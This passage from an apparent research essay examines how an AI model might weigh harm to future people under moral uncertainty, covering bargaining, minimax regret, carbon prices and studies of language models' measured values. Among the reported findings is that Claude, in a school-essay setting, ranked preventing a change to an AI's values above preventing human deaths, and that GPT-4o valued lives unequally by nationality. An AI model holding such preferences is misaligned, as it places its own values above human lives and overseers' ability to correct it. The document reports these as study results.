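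A parliament's insensitivity to stakes is less attractive when a high-stakes view is reasonably credible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism. This person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, so it seems they should avoid it. But if the only question is whether to eat meat, a parliament would vote 60 to 40 in favor. A voting rule for software agents, tested in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), also completely ignored the stakes in a trolley problem.

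Delegates can respond to stakes in a limited way if the agenda is broad enough. Delegates who oppose eating meat could give up votes on matters they care less about in return for a vegetarian dinner. To make such trades, each delegate only has to compare the importance of different decisions under their own view, so they don't need a common scale for comparing stakes across views.

### Does it matter how the designer counts the views?

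When the designer followed the most credible view, the answer depended on how finely the views were divided. A parliament largely avoids this problem, because the delegates for ten versions of utilitarianism, nine for each, can vote together as a bloc of ninety. The weighted Nash formula avoids it too. If the designer splits View B into two identical views with half the credence each, their exponents add up to the original exponent and the result stays the same.

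The equal-power version doesn't have this advantage. Suppose the designer replaces View B with two nearly identical views, with δ at 1.49% and 1.51% and 25% credence in each. If each has its own bargainer, the equal-power price falls from $126 to about $117. Kaczmarek and colleagues say the difference between the two versions is unimportant for their purposes, since credences still affect the result through the fallback. But a designer with many similar values of δ should use the weighted version.

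### Dividing resources by credence

A person could also give each view control of a share of their resources. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor torn between global health and future generations. With 60% credence in the view that favours global health, the donor would give 60% of the money to that cause and 40% to the other. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, combined this kind of division with bargaining, and Kaczmarek and colleagues developed the combination further.

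MEC rarely recommends splitting a donation between causes. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a view on which a dollar spent on deworming does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% in a view that reverses the ratio. If a dollar spent on the less effective cause is worth 1 on both views, a dollar for deworming has an expected value of 3.4 and a dollar for soup kitchens 2.6, so MEC recommends giving all the money to deworming. Many people would rather split it, and some large philanthropists appear to do so.

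But a simple split can be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people gravely wrongs them. Half the money would go to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. Spending all of it on malaria bed nets would be better by both views' standards. The split therefore serves only as a fallback, and representatives of the two views can agree to any deal that both consider better than the split.

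When a choice can't be divided, each view's share becomes its chance of deciding. In one case, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. One view counts every animal equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A coin toss over which shaft to block has an expected value of 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so both views' representatives agree to it over the coin toss.

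If no deal is possible, the lottery can produce alarming results. Someone with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. The three philosophers disagree about whether this is acceptable. Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery, which here means leaving the man alone.

If Views A and B each controlled half of the assistant's actions, the arrangement would cost each view about $19 per action, the same as the coin toss. The analogy with property therefore supports the fallback that leads to $126. However, the analogy fits a donor better than an assistant, because donors own the money they divide, while neither the user nor the developer has a right to impose $1,000 of harm on people a century from now.

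Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise another difficulty for splitting. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, a 60–40 split is as good under Nash's formula as a 60–40 lottery for the whole sum, because the two have the same expected value on each view. People who want to split their donations probably wouldn't be as happy to toss a weighted coin. The standing price doesn't have this problem, since $126 is better than the coin toss on both views.

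### Which uncertainties suit a parliament?

In *What are the key uncertainties that are well-suited to a parliamentary approach?*, Moss (2025) suggests using parliaments for narrower questions than which moral theory is true, such as how to weigh saving lives against raising incomes. He thinks they have particular advantages when values are hard to put on one scale, when people might otherwise ignore a view with low credence, and when an average would hide differences of opinion.

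The choice of δ fits the first description because Views A and B have no agreed exchange rate. Low-credence views are a harder case. A parliament guarantees them some delegates, but whether those delegates achieve anything depends on the fallback and on whether they have something to trade.

Moss illustrates hidden differences with a population in which 45% of people think a life has infinite value and 55% give it a finite value. The median is finite and doesn't reflect the 45%'s view, while the mean is infinite whatever finite values the others give. Delegates for the 45% could still bargain, because they can rank policies by the number of lives saved. They would accept any deal that saves more lives than the fallback, without having to give a life a finite value. But since the percentages describe opinion in a population, the result would be a political compromise.

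## Can the assistant decide without averaging over moral views?

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) requires an exchange rate between moral views, and bargaining requires a fallback. An assistant needs neither if the same action is best under every view. To check, it can average over the possible facts within each view and compare which actions come out best, without adding one view's numbers to another's.

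In the two-view example, the $1,000 harm in 100 years has a present value of $202 on View A and $50 on View B. The views conflict over an action that gains the user $110, but on both views the assistant should refuse if the gain is below $50 and go ahead if it is above $202. In those cases MEC gives the same answer whatever the credences and exchange rate, and a moral parliament would be unanimous.

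### The switching value

A moral parameter's switching value is the value at which the recommendation changes. Designers can find it by running the model at several values, as Morgan and Henrion advise for value judgements, or in simple cases by setting the price of the harm equal to the gain. For a harm H in T years and a gain G today, this gives

δ* = ln(H/G)/T − ηg

If growth is 1.5% and η = 1, the first term is 2.21% and δ* is 0.71%, so the assistant should refuse if δ is below 0.71%.

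Uncertainty about the facts can change the switching value. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, the designer averages the two resulting prices within each view, and δ* rises to 0.83%. Using the average growth rate of 1.5% would leave out this effect.

The recommendation also depends on the other moral parameter, η. At 1.5% growth, it changes where the discount rate, δ + 1.5% × η, equals 2.21%. In the surveys of discounting experts, the median parameters of both economists and philosophers give a rate of about 2%, so both favour refusing. But the three philosophers who chose a δ of zero and an η of 2 get a rate of 3%. They reject pure time preference but would still go ahead, because they expect the victims to be richer.

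The views disagree less about harm that comes sooner. If the $1,000 harm is only ten years away, its price is $852 on View A and $741 on View B, so they disagree only when the user's gain is between those figures. At 100 years, if users' gains are spread evenly from $0 to $300, the views disagree on about half of all actions.

This method doesn't need credences, but it needs a list of credible views. If the designer adds a view on which future people don't count at all, the views disagree about every gain between $0 and $202. Leaving that view out is a moral judgement, though an easier one than deciding whether it deserves a credence of 1% or 3%.

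### Germany's two carbon prices

The German Environment Agency's current guidance, *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025), recommends a value of €990 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 for people who weight all generations equally, and €345 for people who discount future welfare by 1% a year (δ = 1%). It advises each group to repeat the analysis with the other group's figure.

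The prices come from GIVE, a climate-economy model that draws its uncertain inputs at random over many runs. The discount rate varies between runs because economic growth does, but δ is fixed at either 0% or 1% for each price. Each price therefore averages over empirical possibilities within one moral view. In Hope's PAGE09, by contrast, δ was also drawn at random.

| Gas emitted in 2025 | Price per tonne, δ = 1% | Price per tonne, δ = 0% | Ratio |
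|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | €345 | €990 | 2.9 |
| Nitrous oxide | €118,700 | €282,300 | 2.4 |
| Methane | €5,800 | €9,220 | 1.6 |

The ratio is lowest for methane, presumably because it leaves the atmosphere much faster than the other two gases, so more of its damage comes early.

Suppose that flying a user's machine parts emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and shipping them emits almost none. At these prices, the assistant should choose shipping if flying is worth less than €690 to the user, and flying if it is worth more than €1,980. Between those figures, the answer depends on δ. Eser and colleagues note that burning fuel at high altitude does more damage, and suggest multiplying a flight's emissions by three when no more specific figure is available. That raises the limits to €2,070 and €5,940, so this empirical correction changes the price slightly more than the choice of δ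 does.

The harms that GIVE leaves out, such as tipping points, conflict and the loss of biodiversity, may matter even more. Eser and colleagues expect that including more of them, or taking a precautionary approach, would raise the prices at least tenfold. If so, both views would rule out many of the actions on which they now seem to differ.

### Minimising the largest regret

When the views conflict, a designer can still choose without assigning credences to them by using minimax regret. An option's regret on a view is how much worse it is than the best available option on that view. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret across the views is smallest.

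DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the rule to six climate models and seven discount rates from 1% to 7%. They found the best path of emissions cuts for each of the 42 combinations and added a policy of doing nothing. They then calculated each policy's regret under each combination, which is how much more it would cost, in cuts and climate damage together, than the best policy for that combination. They repeated this for nine sets of assumptions about costs and damage. Every time, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was one designed for a 2% discount rate, and in seven of the nine cases it kept peak warming below 2°C.

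The rule favours a low discount rate because doing too little looks so costly at low rates. In one illustrative case, doing nothing costs 0.79% of the present value of future world output at a 5% rate, against 0.51% for the best policy. At 1%, the figures are 42% and 3.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on the lowest rate in the set. DeCanio and colleagues stopped at 1% because their optimisation problem has no solution at zero.

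They also see the rule as a way to build consensus, since it limits how bad the policy can be from anyone's point of view. But comparing regrets across views requires a common unit, so the exchange-rate problem returns. In the bargaining example, the loss on each view grows with the square of the distance between the standing price and that view's own price. When losses are measured in present dollars, a standing price of $126, halfway between $50 and $202, minimizes the largest regret.

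To express regret in year-100 dollars, the designer multiplies View A's regret by about 5 and View B's by about 20. View B's regret grows more, so the price moves towards that view's $50. The two regrets are equal at a price of $100, where each is about $85 in year-100 dollars. The decision on the $110 action alone also changes with the unit, as it did under MEC with equal credences. The assistant refuses in present dollars and goes ahead in year-100 dollars.

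Minimax regret also doesn't depend on how plausible each view is. Adding the view that future people don't count lowers the standing price from $126 to $101 in present dollars, whether the designer gives that view a credence of 30% or one in a million. So a designer who uses minimax regret has to be stricter than one who uses MEC about which views to include.

### Options that are better on every view

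Dominance avoids comparing stakes between moral views. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every view in some set, and better on at least one. In *Spaces for Agreement*, Dietz and Matei (2016) tested climate policies against every way of discounting welfare that gives later years less weight, combined with every utility function on which more consumption is never worse. They didn't have to choose a rate of pure time preference (δ) or an elasticity of marginal utility (η).

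Their condition for dominance uses the probability that consumption is below a given level in each year, summed over every year up to a given date. A policy dominates if this total is never higher than the alternative's, for any level and any date, and is sometimes lower.

Dietz and Matei ran the DICE climate-economy model 1,000 times with eight uncertain inputs. They compared business as usual with five policies that cap atmospheric carbon dioxide at between 450 and 650 parts per million. None of the five dominated business as usual, because emissions cuts cost money before they bring any benefit, and because if productivity grows very slowly, emissions stay so low that even mild cuts aren't worth their cost.

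The first reason also applies to an assistant. If the user gains now and others lose later, a sufficiently impatient view will favour going ahead. Refusing can dominate only if the designer excludes the most impatient views.

Dietz and Matei therefore measured how badly each policy failed the test, as a share of the total difference between the two sets of outcomes. The failure was 0.009% for the 650 limit and 0.39% for the 450 limit. They conclude that only people with "extreme" combinations of time and risk preferences would oppose large cuts.

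"Extreme" preferences include more here than the word suggests. The proof applies to people for whom the largest value of −v′(t)u′(x) is at most (1/γ − 1) times the smallest, where v is the discount function, u is utility and γ is the size of the failure. For the 450 limit, that allows a ratio of about 257. But at a δ of 1.5%, discounting alone produces a ratio of about 350 between 2005 and 2395, the period DICE covers. So the proof does not cover someone with Nordhaus's δ, although such a person might still favour the limit. Dietz and Matei acknowledge that nobody yet has the data to say with confidence which preferences are extreme. Their results also depend on how steeply damage rises with temperature in their version of DICE.

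### Evidence or ethics?

Keeping moral views separate can also show what kind of disagreement is holding up a decision. Researchers at Delft University of Technology designed a climate model, JUSTICE, for this purpose. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how it calculates warming with a fast climate simulator that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also uses, and calculates the damage and the cost of cutting emissions with the economic side of an existing regional model.

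Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026), in *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, distinguish two problems that modellers often treat as one. Under deep uncertainty, people don't know or can't agree on the right model or the probabilities. Under normative uncertainty, they disagree about values and priorities. More scientific evidence may resolve a deadlock over models or probabilities, but a deadlock over values calls for ethical deliberation.

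*Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models* (Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel, 2026), by the same team, reports a separate set of policies for each conception of justice. Each set contains the policies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. A utilitarian approach spreads emissions cuts fairly evenly across regions. A prioritarian one, which gives extra weight to the worse off, recommends deeper cuts and assigns more of them to rich regions. Normative uncertainty explains over half of the variation in recommended cuts for 2050, and the climate's response to emissions explains the least. Socioeconomic uncertainty matters more towards the end of the century.

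Such shares depend on how widely the modellers vary each input, so a narrower range of moral views would presumably have produced a smaller share. Someone using JUSTICE also still has to choose a policy from the set. Biswas and colleagues find that the overall level of ambition depends on this choice, while the conception of justice determines where the cuts happen.

### Who should choose?

If credible moral views still conflict when the facts are settled, someone has to choose between them. The developer is well placed to do so, because it writes the assistant's objective and can treat millions of similar bookings alike. But developers make money by pleasing users, and the people harmed never gave developers this authority.

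Users can reply that they normally decide for themselves whether to send something by air, and that they are responsible for the decision. An assistant that overrules them on a disputed moral question imposes its developer's morality. But the user gets the $110, and a user who can choose any δ can choose one that permits whatever they want. Restricting users to credible views doesn't help much, since they can still pick View B every time. A developer could instead let users raise the weight on harm to others but not lower it below a set minimum. That respects users who want to be more careful, but someone other than the user has to set the minimum.

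The law could set the price, which would then apply to every developer, and voters could remove the politicians responsible for it. The British government already sets a rate of pure time preference (δ) for its own decisions, with advice from experts. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* cites a plausible range of 0 to 1% for δ and adopts 0.5%. It adds 1% for the risk of catastrophe and 2% for growth, which makes a discount rate of 3.5%. The research centre CETEx recommends a δ of zero instead. The Treasury has since published a response to its *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026).

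Legal prices can change abruptly when the government changes, as the American carbon price has. They may also leave out most of the victims. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines the social value of a proposal as its value to UK residents. An assistant that adopted this definition would ignore nearly everyone harmed by the freight it books.

A public process could give the choice more legitimacy. Bedi, Yoden and Pandya (2026), in *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research*, want decision-makers to explain and answer for the values behind their discount rates and aversion to inequality. The framework they use also requires relevant evidence, input from those affected, and a way to revise decisions. Without that explanation, the numbers can be hard to interpret. For example, someone might combine a high discount rate with strong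 aversion to inequality because they think helping poor people today will leave later generations better able to cope.

Participation doesn't guarantee a just result, however. *How to build a campfire?* (2026), a paper on building energy models with the people affected, points out that participants bring their own interests and assumptions about justice. It proposes discussing those assumptions openly, by asking what a given outcome would imply for a particular question of justice. That discussion would still leave out people who will be harmed a century from now, because they can't take part in it.

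In *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, Mintz-Woo (2021) argues for relying on experts, but not moral philosophers, to set the discounting parameters δ and η. Philosophical arguments can support special values such as a δ of zero, but no such argument shows that η should be 2. Stern relied on moral reasoning for δ and on observed behaviour for η, and the economist Partha Dasgupta criticised the inconsistency. Mintz-Woo thinks the two parameters should be treated alike, so philosophers, who are implausible judges of η, shouldn't set δ either. People who work with these parameters have a better feel for what changing them does, so their intuitions should count for more. In the thesis summarised in *Moral Uncertainty Over Policy Evaluation*, Mintz-Woo also prefers these domain experts to the general public.

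The main democratic objection is that nobody has shown that experts' preferences are better than other people's. Mintz-Woo replies that some preferences are better informed in morally relevant ways. That is plausible up to a point. A modeller who knows that raising δ by one percentage point can cut a carbon price by two thirds will avoid mistakes that a newcomer would make. But that knowledge doesn't settle what δ should be, and the economists surveyed by Drupp and colleagues chose values from 0 to 8%. Leaving the choice to experts therefore brings back the problem of combining their answers.

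Switching values also make philosophers more useful than Mintz-Woo allows. In the two-view example, a convincing argument that δ is zero would be enough for the assistant to refuse, provided η is below about 1.47, so nobody has to decide between a δ of 0.5% and one of 0.6%. Philosophers have much less to offer on whether η is below that value, so the case for experts is stronger for η.

### The costs of keeping views separate

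An assistant can't avoid a conflict by declining to act, because refusing costs the user $110 and is wrong under View B. If it asked for guidance whenever the views disagreed, it would interrupt half the actions in the standing-price example.

*Pareto climate economics* (Botta, Jansson and Richter, 2026) has a similar limit. It keeps the cost of climate policy separate from the damage the policy prevents. This avoids putting a contested price on damage, but it can't recommend a particular level of spending. The paper also argues that how people look at uncertain damage affects which policies they support. It assumes that the outcome is most uncertain at middling levels of effort, so people who focus on the worst case will see little benefit in moderate spending and favour either very little or as much as possible, while optimists will tend to agree on something moderate. The argument rests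 on simple diagrams instead of data, but it gives designers a reason to be careful about showing users only the worst case for each view.

The number of results also grows quickly as moral parameters are added. Two possible values for each of five parameters give 32 combinations, more than most people booking freight want to read. Eser and colleagues vary only δ and still have to print many of their transport tables twice. When only one parameter is in doubt, a switching value can reduce the results to one sentence. For the $110 action, the assistant could tell the user that going ahead is justified only if welfare in 100 years counts for less than about half as much as welfare today.

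When people pass on separate results, they can also leave some out or mix them together. The agency's press release, *Climate action pays off*, puts the damage from Germany's 2024 emissions at €647 billion, with all generations weighted equally. It leaves out the figure of roughly €225 billion that the handbook's carbon dioxide prices would give at a δ of 1%. The headline of Table.Media's *Costs of climate change* (2026) gives only the €345 price, which uses a δ of 1%, while a caption below it gives the €647 billion, which uses a δ of zero. The article's summary does mention that the estimates depend on how one weights the generations.

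Other moral choices are never offered as options. Both German prices use equity weights that correspond to an η of 1, and those weights ignore differences in income within Germany. A developer who offered users both prices would let them choose how much weight to give future generations, but not how much extra weight to give harm to poorer people.

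## How do existing AI systems handle moral uncertainty about harm to others?

Researchers have built small programs that assign credences to several moral views and combine them by an explicit rule. Commercial assistants run on language models, which developers mostly instruct in words, as Anthropic does in its constitution, rather than by entering credences or externality weights. Any weight these models give to harm therefore shows only in their choices.

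### Agents that vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on trolley problems in a grid world. A trolley moves one square at a time towards X people, and the agent can step on a switch to divert it towards a single bystander. Each moral view has its own reward function, so the agent can learn by trial and error which actions that view favours. The utilitarian function counts everyone harmed, while the deontological function counts only harm that the agent causes.

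Their first rule, Nash voting, gives each view the same budget of votes for a whole run. At every step, the program collects votes for and against each action, multiplies each view's votes by its credence, and takes the action with the highest total. When a run contained only one decision, the rule ignored the stakes, because the voters had no later decision to save votes for and spent their whole budgets even when little was at stake. When a run contained two trolley problems and the size of the second was unknown, the trained voters saved some of their budget if the first was minor, so the stakes began to affect the result.

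Nash voting also failed to produce compromises. In another problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores are −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological scores are −4, −1 and 0. If X is 10 and the credences are equal, averaging gives −2.5, −1.5 and −5, so diverting the trolley is best. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never diverted it, because it took the option that scored best on whichever view had more credence.

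Their second rule, variance voting, is a form of the variance normalisation described earlier. Variance normalisation ignores the stakes when it is applied to a single choice between two options, but Ecoffet and Lehman calculate the variance over all the situations an agent meets, so a view has more influence in situations where more is at stake for it. An agent using this rule responded to the stakes and diverted the trolley when the credences were similar.

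The rule would also give the assistant in the two-view example a price that doesn't depend on the unit. With equal credences and gains from $0 to $300, as in the standing-price example, variance voting sets the price at about $136 whether the unit is present dollars or dollars of year 100, so the assistant refuses the action that gains $110. But if the gains in training only go up to $150, the price falls to about $91 and the assistant goes ahead. Most gains are then close to View B's price of $50 and far from View A's price of $202, so View B's scores have the smaller spread, and dividing by that spread gives View B more influence. A developer could therefore change the exchange rate between moral views just by choosing different training examples.

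Adding an option that is bad on both moral views can also change the agent's choice. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on the utilitarian view and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but adding it increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley. Nash voting didn't have this problem.

The framework lets each moral view have its own discount factor, so it could represent Views A and B directly. The experiments were short and used no discounting.

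### Trimming extreme views

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) look for rules that keep views with tiny credences from determining decisions. They describe a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian view, with 99% credence, scores going left −1 and going right −2. A deontological view, with 1% credence, treats abandoning the person in plain sight as far worse, and scores going left −10,000 and going right −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are about −101 for left and −12 for right, so a robot that maximizes expected choiceworthiness (MEC) goes right.

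They prove that the example generalizes. For any views an agent already holds and any credence, however small, someone could add views that have no more than that credence but determine MEC's whole ranking. The same is true of maximin, which chooses the option whose worst score is highest.

One proposed alternative is a trimmed mean. For each option, the program removes the highest and lowest scores, up to a fixed share of the total credence at each end, and averages the rest. With 10% trimming, the deontological view is excluded and the robot goes left. Another alternative is to choose the option with the highest median score. A group of views with less than half the credence can't dominate the median in this way.

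Both rules have drawbacks. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median gives no weight to other views once one view has more than half the credence, however high the stakes are for the others. The trimmed mean can change abruptly after a small change in credence. In the earlier example, $1 million of harm in 400 years is worth about $1,660 today on View A and $6 on View B. With 10% trimming, the price is $6 if the designer has 10% credence in View A, but about $188 at 11%. The rule also doesn't distinguish absurd views from respectable minority views, so a designer who trims 10% to block absurd views may also remove the only view that gives much weight to people in the distant future.

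### Counting objections

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that chooses the plan with the fewest objections, weighted by the probability of each outcome, instead of adding up scores from different moral views. For each way a plan could turn out, the program checks whether anyone looking back would have a fair objection. An objection counts if another plan could have turned out better on some moral view and also looked better on that view beforehand. Suppose a company can launch a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it launches the beauty product, people can object that it passed up the chance to save lives, but they can't object if it researches the drug and fails, because the gamble was reasonable.

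The people who approve the system rank moral views instead of assigning them credences. The system represents uncertainty between views by letting them share a rank. An objection based on one view doesn't count against a plan that is better according to a higher-ranked view.

Kolker and colleagues tested this on a standard dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the program chose theft, with an objection score of 0.109. When Carla's welfare came first, Hal had to wait at home. Adding an absolute ban on stealing, at the same rank as both people's welfare, raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the decision.

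The method ignores the size of the losses, which makes it a poor fit for an externality weight. In the two-view example, with the views ranked equally and a certain harm of $1,000, each option draws one objection, so they tie. If the harm is instead equally likely to be $500 or $1,500, refusing is still certain to draw an objection on View B, but going ahead draws one on View A only if the harm is $1,500. The assistant therefore goes ahead, even though the expected harm hasn't changed and the action is still bad on View A.

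The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with the length of a plan. The insulin problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues recommend their program for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Credences that depend on the action

An agent might be better at applying one moral view than another. The robot in *Accounting for Context* can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right. The insulin matters only if a military blockade continues, which the robot can't predict well with its limited computing power. The paper therefore lowers the robot's credence in utilitarianism only when it evaluates the left room.

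It then proves that such adjustments can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option above another if every view does. In this variant of the robot's choice, both views rank the left room higher.

| | Score, left room | Credence used | Score, right room | Credence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
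| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes right, against both views, because the view that gives higher scores to everything has more weight in the evaluation of the right room. If the robot used credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for both rooms, the right room would score only 1.2. The result applies to many ways of combining views, but only when the credences can vary from one action to another. Ordinary MEC uses one set of credences, so it can't violate the principle.

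In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil compare the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They don't consider the reversal necessarily a flaw. But the adjustment seems to mistake doubt about the facts for doubt about a moral theory. Whether a blockade will continue is a factual question, and a robot that can't answer it should widen its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save. Its inability to predict the blockade is no evidence against utilitarianism. An assistant would make the same mistake if it lowered its credence in View A because climate damage is hard to forecast.

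### Exchange rates between lives

In language models, researchers have to work backwards from choices to weights. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which one they preferred, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed and fitted a utility to each outcome. The fit assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, so the probability of choosing x over y is

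P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit was better for larger models, and the largest had inconsistent cycles of preferences less than 1% of the time.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number saved and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Researchers calculate the exchange rate by finding the numbers of lives at which two curves have equal utility. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Country-specific values of a statistical life would give roughly the opposite order for those three countries. Equity weights, which give more weight to poorer people, can't explain the high value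 placed on Japanese lives either, since Japan is rich. When researchers ask such a model directly, it may answer that it has no preference between countries.

The exact rates deserve some caution because, on a logarithmic curve, a small error in utility becomes a large error in lives. If two countries have the same a, an error of 0.7a in the gap between their curves can double the exchange rate. The curve also implies that going from 10 lives saved to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An assistant that acted on it would give less and less weight to each additional victim, whereas the simple objective at the start, which multiplies harm by a fixed w, counts each one equally.

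The method also can't separate moral uncertainty from other reasons for an inconsistent answer. A model that picks one outcome 70% of the time might have a weak preference for it, or might be responding to two conflicting moral considerations. The fitted σ covers both cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on something. When asked about their general preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice between A and B hides this neutrality. "It depends" may be the best available answer from a system whose developers haven't settled the moral question, but an assistant booking freight still needs a way to choose between the options.

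### Patience about money

Mazeika and colleagues measured models' time preference by offering them $1,000 now or a different sum in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they found the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 today. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, on which the yearly discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. People's choices often follow this kind of curve too.

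*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard 27-question test of human impatience. The test assumes that a sum D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value, so a higher k means more impatience. Claude and Gemini both had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people and 0.025 for heroin patients. With the models' k, $100 in 100 days is worth $86 today, compared with $43 for ordinary people. The two models may have the same score only because the test is coarse.

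We can't infer a model's δ from these figures, since an impatient answer may reflect the chance to invest the money or the risk that the later payment never comes. The tests also cover delays of only months or a few years, so an assistant's design shouldn't rely on extending the results to a century. Although the models look patient by human standards, extending their curve that far would value $1,000 of harm at $17, well below View B's $50.

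A wider set of tests might separate the preference parameters better. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines answers from fifteen economic choice tests, because no single test identifies every parameter. Its statistical model allows for random lapses, so a mistaken answer need not count as a preference.

### How much the wording matters

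Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held up when they translated the prompts into seven languages, rephrased them or added unrelated text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task, asking five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or with no task at all. Across 50 outcomes, the broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. The exchange rates between outcomes changed much more. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times.

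The monetary price of a life varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median. A change of that size would raise a price of $80 to $151, enough to reverse the decision on an action that gains the user $110. Some of the changes also affected the ranking. When Claude was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions, preventing a change to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death there. This was true of two regions in the video-blog setting and none in the other settings.

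Comparing the highest and lowest of five noisy measurements exaggerates the typical difference. The average shift between two settings was smaller, about a factor of 1.55. But the variation doesn't seem to be only noise. In a related experiment on how one model ranked countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while rephrasing the question did in 10%. Trhlik and colleagues also argue that asking without a task isn't neutral, because it produces its own formal, essay-like reasoning.

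Other studies disagree about how stable the answers are. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much money a user should accept for an inconvenience. Switching from English to another language almost always raised the sum, in some cases a hundredfold. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred prices from hotel choices. Rephrasing the scenario had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro but a large effect on Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes put a negative price on a desirable feature. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that value-guided decisions were highly stable across prompts, and that ten models' value scores in English and Chinese correlated at 0.954 or higher.

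These results can be reconciled because a correlation compares the pattern of scores, so it would still be perfect if every price doubled. Models may have fairly stable priorities without having stable prices. Stable priorities alone don't give a stable externality weight, because the weight specifies an amount.

### Does more harm count for more?

If an assistant gives any weight to harm, increasing the harm should never make it more willing to act. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a general version of this requirement. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

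The three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed between 25% and 54% of the comparisons without step-by-step reasoning, and between 58% and 74% with it. The middle-sized model did best both times, so coherence didn't simply increase with size.

The test is strict in that a model fails if it chooses a better version 48% of the time and the next worse one 50%, a difference that could easily be noise. It is also lenient, because a model passes if it always rejects all seven versions, even though that shows no sensitivity to how good they are. Even so, a pass rate of 58% is low for a system that would have to distinguish $500 of harm from $1,500.

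### From answers to behaviour

The preferences measured by a questionnaire may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers told the models to try harder, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

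This is good evidence that the models don't pursue the fitted utilities as goals in everything they do. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that books freight, because that assistant chooses between outcomes directly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility outcome over 60% of the time on open-ended questions. Zhou and Ackerman also found that harm to others could affect the models' work. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the judges preferred the resulting work to work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

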